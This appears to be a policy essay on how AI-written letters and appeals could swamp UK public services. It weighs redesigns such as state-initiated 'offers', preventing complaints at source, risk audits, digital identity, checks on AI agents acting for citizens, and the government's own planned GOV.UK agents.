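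The available evidence, such as the 20-page challenges that reach the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, suggests that AI makes it easier for people to continue a dispute after an answer they dislike. It doesn't show that faster decisions lead to more challenges than slow ones, since the same people might have objected either way.

If each reply took an officer two hours and 30% of replies brought another letter, a complaint would need 1.43 replies on average, or about 2.9 hours of work. If AI cut the time per reply by a third, to 80 minutes, the work would fall to 1.9 hours.

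But if 60% of the new replies lead to another letter, each complaint needs 2.5 replies and takes 3.3 hours, more than before the council bought the software. The saving disappears once just over half of them do. These figures are invented, but a council could easily replace them with its own by counting how many people write again, separately for replies drafted with and without AI.

The content of the reply probably matters more than its speed. Answering 14 legal points in two pages of polished prose gives the tenant's chatbot 14 things to dispute. There is much less to argue about if the reply admits the missed appointments, gives a date for the inspection and names the person who will come, provided the inspection then takes place.

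## Could services be redesigned so that fewer people need to write?

Some services could stop asking people to write at all, mainly those that pay a benefit or set a tax by fixed rules. Redesign would do much less to reduce the need to write in planning disputes, unfair dismissal claims and complaints about poor care.

The case for redesign rests on the view that the state rationed its services by making them difficult to use, and that AI has exposed this. The Economist's leader, excerpted by The Living Library, traces the rationing to the 20th century, when governments gave citizens broad rights to object, obtain information and seek redress. Few people had the time, temperament or money to pursue a case to the end, so governments never had to pay for everyone to use these rights.

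### Is Britain especially exposed?

Freedman thinks the UK is particularly badly placed because its government is extremely centralised, it depends heavily on national regulators and tribunals, and its councils are short of money. The growth in freedom of information appeals shows the effect of depending on a national regulator, since complaints about thousands of authorities all go to the ICO.

Loosemore adds a fourth reason. A journalist at the French newspaper *Les Echos* told him that Britain will suffer first "because you govern in prose". British forms, guidance, decisions and appeals consist mostly of words, which language models handle best.

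These arguments are plausible, but nobody has tested them against other countries. Schmitz and colleagues found suspected flooding in 11 of the 12 countries they searched, but their method cannot show where it is worst. Some of the most severe cases come from Germany, a federal country.

Centralisation can also make a problem easier to fix. The government can change Universal Credit for the whole of Great Britain at once. But 361 councils collect bins (Loosemore, 2026, *What the Cabinet Secretary’s new Frontier Teams will need*), and a better way to report a missed bin would have to reach all of them.

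### From claims to offers

Most British services are what Loosemore calls "declarative". A person describes their circumstances and attaches evidence, and the state decides whether to believe them. He argues that this approach stops working once anyone can produce a convincing claim without effort, because officials can no longer use effort as a sign of need.

He proposes that the state make an offer instead, using information it already holds and has the person's consent to use. The message would read, "We think you're entitled to this. Tell us if we've got it wrong."

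Loosemore says tax returns are moving in this direction and the state pension is mostly there. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) calculates the pension from a person's National Insurance record and invites them to apply, but the person still has to claim it. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) is also removing a form for some higher earners who have to repay child benefit. Trendall (2026), in *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?*, reports that employees who newly have to repay it will be able to do so through their tax code, without registering for self assessment.

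A council tax discount shows how the two designs differ. A home with only one adult usually gets 25% off its bill. Suppose a man's partner moves out in May and their bill is £2,000 a year. The discount is worth £500 a year.

At present, he has to know that the discount exists, find the form and say when she left. The council may ask for evidence. If it refuses, he can write to dispute the decision and then appeal to the Valuation Tribunal for free. A chatbot can help at every stage, and it could easily produce a four-page letter about a disagreement over one date.

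Under Loosemore's design, the council's software would detect that the partner had registered at a new address and that only one adult remained at the old one. It would offer the man the discount from the day she left, and he would confirm that nobody else lived there. If she had moved to another council's area, the two councils would need to share their records.

The table gives invented figures for a council where 1,000 people start living alone in a year. When people have to claim, 700 do. When the council makes offers based on its records, it correctly identifies 900 of the 1,000, but also makes 50 offers to people who share their home. Thirty of those 50 correct the mistake. Of the 100 people the council misses, 70 apply as before.

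| | Claims | Offers |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled people who get the discount | 700 | 970 |
| People who get it by mistake | 0 | 20 |
| Applications and corrections for staff to handle | 700 | 100 |
| Cost of the discounts per year | £350,000 | £495,000 |

Staff have 86% fewer messages to deal with, but the discounts cost the council £145,000 more, nearly all of which goes to people who should have had the money already. (The example leaves out false claims, which the council might catch more often by checking its records.)

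This extra cost is a serious obstacle. Schmitz and colleagues point out that governments budget for many services on the assumption that only some eligible people will apply, and that the DWP bases its benefit budgets on past take-up. If offers reached everyone and the budget stayed the same, ministers would have to cut payments or narrow eligibility. mySociety argues that public bodies that face such limits should at least choose their criteria openly. The ICO, for example, uses public benefit to decide which FOI complaints to prioritise, and the British Academy chooses partly at random among applications that score above a set level.

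### What people could lose

Loosemore accepts that his proposal has drawbacks. A computer needs precise rules, so officials may lose the freedom to consider somebody's particular circumstances. For instance, the law lets a council reduce any council tax bill at its discretion, and people in hardship can ask it to. The council would not find in any database that a man is spending his savings on his mother's care. If it replaced this discretion with a fixed income limit, people would no longer need to write long letters explaining their situation, but somebody who earned £1 too much would get nothing.

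The curbs on appeals that Loosemore predicts would be especially dangerous in a system that relies on data, because one faulty source can affect thousands of people at once. In 2025 HMRC suspended about 23,500 child benefit claims after Home Office travel records suggested the parents had left the country for good. Many had only been on holiday and had to prove they still lived in the UK. An automated service with poor data can therefore cause a sudden rise in justified complaints.

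Privacy is also a problem. Loosemore would ask for people's consent, but someone who needs the money is hardly free to refuse, which is why consent is often a weak legal basis for public bodies to use personal data. Sharing records can also endanger people. A woman who has left a violent partner may not want her old council to learn her new address, and if he were offered a single-adult discount because she had registered elsewhere, he could learn when she did so.

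The government plans to try a cautious version of this idea in Liverpool from January 2027. Its engineers will work with the city region to explore whether combining records from different services helps advisers find 16- to 24-year-olds who need support before they ask for it, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026). The partners must agree on data sharing and assess the privacy risks before they use personal information, and trained staff will make the decisions.

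Redesign is also slow and expensive. Schmitz and colleagues say that large projects, such as central registers, can take years or decades and often need new laws. The redesigns they found that responded to AI were all small, such as a South Korean service for checking whether a case number is genuine.

The UK's plans are modest too. Trendall reports that a new government unit, CustomerFirst, is due to transform up to four priority services by March 2028. In November 2026 the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, proposed small "Frontier Teams" in departments with permission to rethink whole services. Loosemore welcomed the idea but warned the teams against spending the Budget's new £50 million AI fund piecemeal on chatbots and Copilot licences.

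Old computer systems may hold back redesign. The technology department closed several AI pilots in 2026, including a chatbot for Citizens Advice staff, to concentrate on replacing outdated systems, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). Dunlop and Rowland, researchers at the Institute for Government think tank, argue in *The government needs to set out how it will achieve its vision* that the government's wider digital plan neither explains clearly enough how it will be achieved nor deals with the barriers.

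### Complaints that an offer cannot replace

The state can make an offer only when it can work out from its records what a person should get. Records won't reliably show that a carer handled a resident roughly or that a head teacher treated a pupil unfairly. Somebody has to describe what happened, and somebody else has to investigate. In employment tribunals, the worker and the employer often disagree about the basic facts.

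Even some benefits would be hard to offer automatically. Personal Independence Payment depends on how a disability affects daily life, which officials cannot judge from a diagnosis in a medical record. Loosemore's proposal would therefore help tax offices and parts of the benefits system much more than MPs' offices, schools or tribunals.

Planning has a different difficulty, because one side's success is the other's failure. mySociety calls this a "zero-sum" interaction and says AI gives both sides a reason to produce more text, which makes more work for everyone. It wants a more collaborative system, in which people work out what they can all accept. This might work for the height of a new block of flats if the developer talks to neighbours before finishing the design. It is less likely to work when the neighbours want no building at all. Councils could still make it clearer that letters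 are not counted as votes, which would remove one reason to generate them.

### Fixing the faults that cause complaints

A simpler way for public bodies to get fewer letters is to make fewer mistakes and tell people what is happening. Managers use the term "failure demand" for work caused by doing something wrong or not doing it at all.

No UK public body seems to have published the share of its AI-written complaints that come from avoidable errors or failures to reply. Ombudsmen's decisions give only a rough idea. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman upheld about 3,700 complaints in 2025–26, or 17% of those it decided. The share involving a fault is probably higher, because the ombudsman rejected many of the others without ruling on what the council had done.

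Benefit appeals suggest a larger share, since claimants won most of the appeals that tribunals decided at a hearing. However, some won with evidence that the original official had never seen, so better decisions would not have prevented every successful appeal.

Trying to prevent complaints can save staff time overall even if it prevents only half of them. Suppose a council landlord misses 100 repair appointments a month, 30 tenants complain, and each complaint takes three hours to handle, for a total of 90 hours. Ringing all 100 tenants with an apology and a new date would take about 17 hours at ten minutes a call. If the calls halved the number of complaints, the council would save 45 hours of complaint handling, or 28 hours after subtracting the time spent on calls.

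Chatbots make these calls more worthwhile. If chatbots led 60 of the 100 tenants to complain instead of 30, the calls would save 90 hours and still take only 17. But the calls would be useless if the repair team missed the new appointments too.

mySociety would apply the same idea to MPs and ombudsmen by helping them learn from many cases together. If 40 constituents of different MPs misunderstand the same benefit letter, each caseworker sees one or two confused people. Somebody with figures from every office could see the pattern and get the DWP to rewrite the letter. Prevention has an obvious limit, however, since people will still challenge correct decisions that they dislike.

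### Which services should change first?

Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for a surge by auditing services to find the most exposed, adding digital identity to those services, and establishing which responses are lawful.

For the audit, they offer a risk matrix of 13 factors. Five cover how likely a service is to be flooded, and eight cover how much damage that would do. They do not apply the matrix to British services in detail, but it is easy to try on two that work very differently.

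| Factors | Employment tribunal claim | Single-adult council tax discount |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do, and who can use it (1–2) | Free chatbots can draft the claim | Free chatbots can explain the form |
| Design of the application (3) | Room for long legal arguments | Mostly short, factual questions |
| Effort it took without AI (4) | High | Low |
| Possible gain (5) | Often thousands of pounds | About £500 a year |
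| Ability to absorb a surge (6–9) | Poor: too few judges and 70,000 open single claims | Good: software can do many of the checks |
| Limits on changing budgets, rules and procedures (10–11) | Tight: a tribunal must deal with every valid claim | Tight: the discount is a legal right |
| Low expected take-up, and the cost of each success (12–13) | Few people used to claim, and a hearing can take days | Each extra discount costs the council £500 |

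The tribunal scores badly on almost every criterion. The discount is unlikely to create much more paperwork, partly because each home can have only one, but it would still cost the council money if more people claimed it.

The matrix doesn't weight the factors, and Schmitz and colleagues have not tested whether it predicts which services get into trouble. For employment tribunals, it adds little to what the backlog already showed. It should be more useful for services that are still coping. Council tax band appeals, for example, used to take a lot of research and can save a household money for years, and Loosemore's 12p agent was about to write one. An audit could flag that service before the appeals arrive.

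The legal review would answer questions that make public bodies hesitate, such as whether a council may insist on an online form, or how far software may decide a routine application. It is probably the cheapest of the three recommendations, and its results would be useful whichever service came under pressure first.

#### What digital identity can and cannot do

If people prove who they are when they sign in, a service can automatically enforce a limit per person. It can also fill in what the government already knows about them, so honest applicants would have less to type.

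Like other identity checks, digital identity does little to limit the length of complaints. It is mandatory in South Korea, where Schmitz and colleagues still found signs that AI was making civil claims more complex.

Knowing who somebody is doesn't establish whether they agreed to what their software is doing. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, proposes three checks for when an AI agent asks a service to do something important. The service would verify who runs the agent, check that the person's permission covers this exact action, and apply its own limits, such as asking the person to confirm anything irreversible. The person would then get a receipt and a way to challenge what the agent had done.

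The first two checks work only if the agent identifies itself. Some agents use a person's ordinary browser, and the service may then be unable to tell the agent from the person. Loosemore therefore emphasises limiting the action, whoever seems to be making the request. For a council tax discount, a confirmation sent to the resident's phone would be enough in most cases.

### The government's own AI agents

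In August 2025 the UK government announced plans for AI agents that would deal with public services on people's behalf. The agents could complete forms and applications and book appointments, according to the government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*. Somebody moving house might ask one to update their driving licence, register them with a new GP and put them on the right electoral roll. Using an agent would be optional, and the government said it could offer them nationally from late 2027 if every stage of testing succeeded.

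Progress since then has been narrower. The government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant on GOV.UK, its main website, starting with employment. Anthropic says the assistant guides people through government processes as well as answering questions. The first pilot looked at how it could help 16- to 24-year-olds explore careers and find jobs or training.

In March 2026 an MP asked how the assistant might affect call centre volumes. The digital minister gave no estimate in his written answer, *Government Departments* (Murray, 2026), but said the pilot would finish soon and an evaluation would follow.

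The public can already use a simpler tool, GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from official guidance in the GOV.UK app. The Government Digital Service (GDS) plans to add "agentic answers" in March 2027. Despite the name, these are faster and more complete answers in a more natural conversation. GDS says the new design will let it add more abilities over time, but its published plans up to March 2027 do not include a general agent that fills in forms. A national launch of such an agent in late 2027 therefore looks ambitious.

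The app may also have limited reach at first. People had downloaded it 316,000 times by the end of December 2025, while it was still in testing (GDS, 2026). GDS has since added features, including personal notifications, that could bring in more users.

#### Would government agents raise or lower demand?

An assistant that only answers questions should slightly reduce demand, because some people will find the right office without ringing the wrong one first. An agent that completes applications would probably increase demand. TNO expects that agents with access to personal data could look for benefits a person is entitled to and apply for all of them. If the government's own agent did this, the government could hardly call the extra demand a failure, since part of the agent's purpose would be to help people get what they are due.

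A government agent could reduce the work each application takes by sending it as clean data from a person whose identity the service had already confirmed. If this cut the staff time per application from 30 minutes to 15, the number of applications could double without increasing the total workload, although the benefits budget would still have to grow.

A government AI agent would probably have little effect on complaints. People are unlikely to ask it to write a legal challenge to the government, and they can easily use ChatGPT or Claude for that. If the government's agent turned down a tenant's application for help with her rent, she could paste its explanation into another chatbot and ask it to write an appeal.
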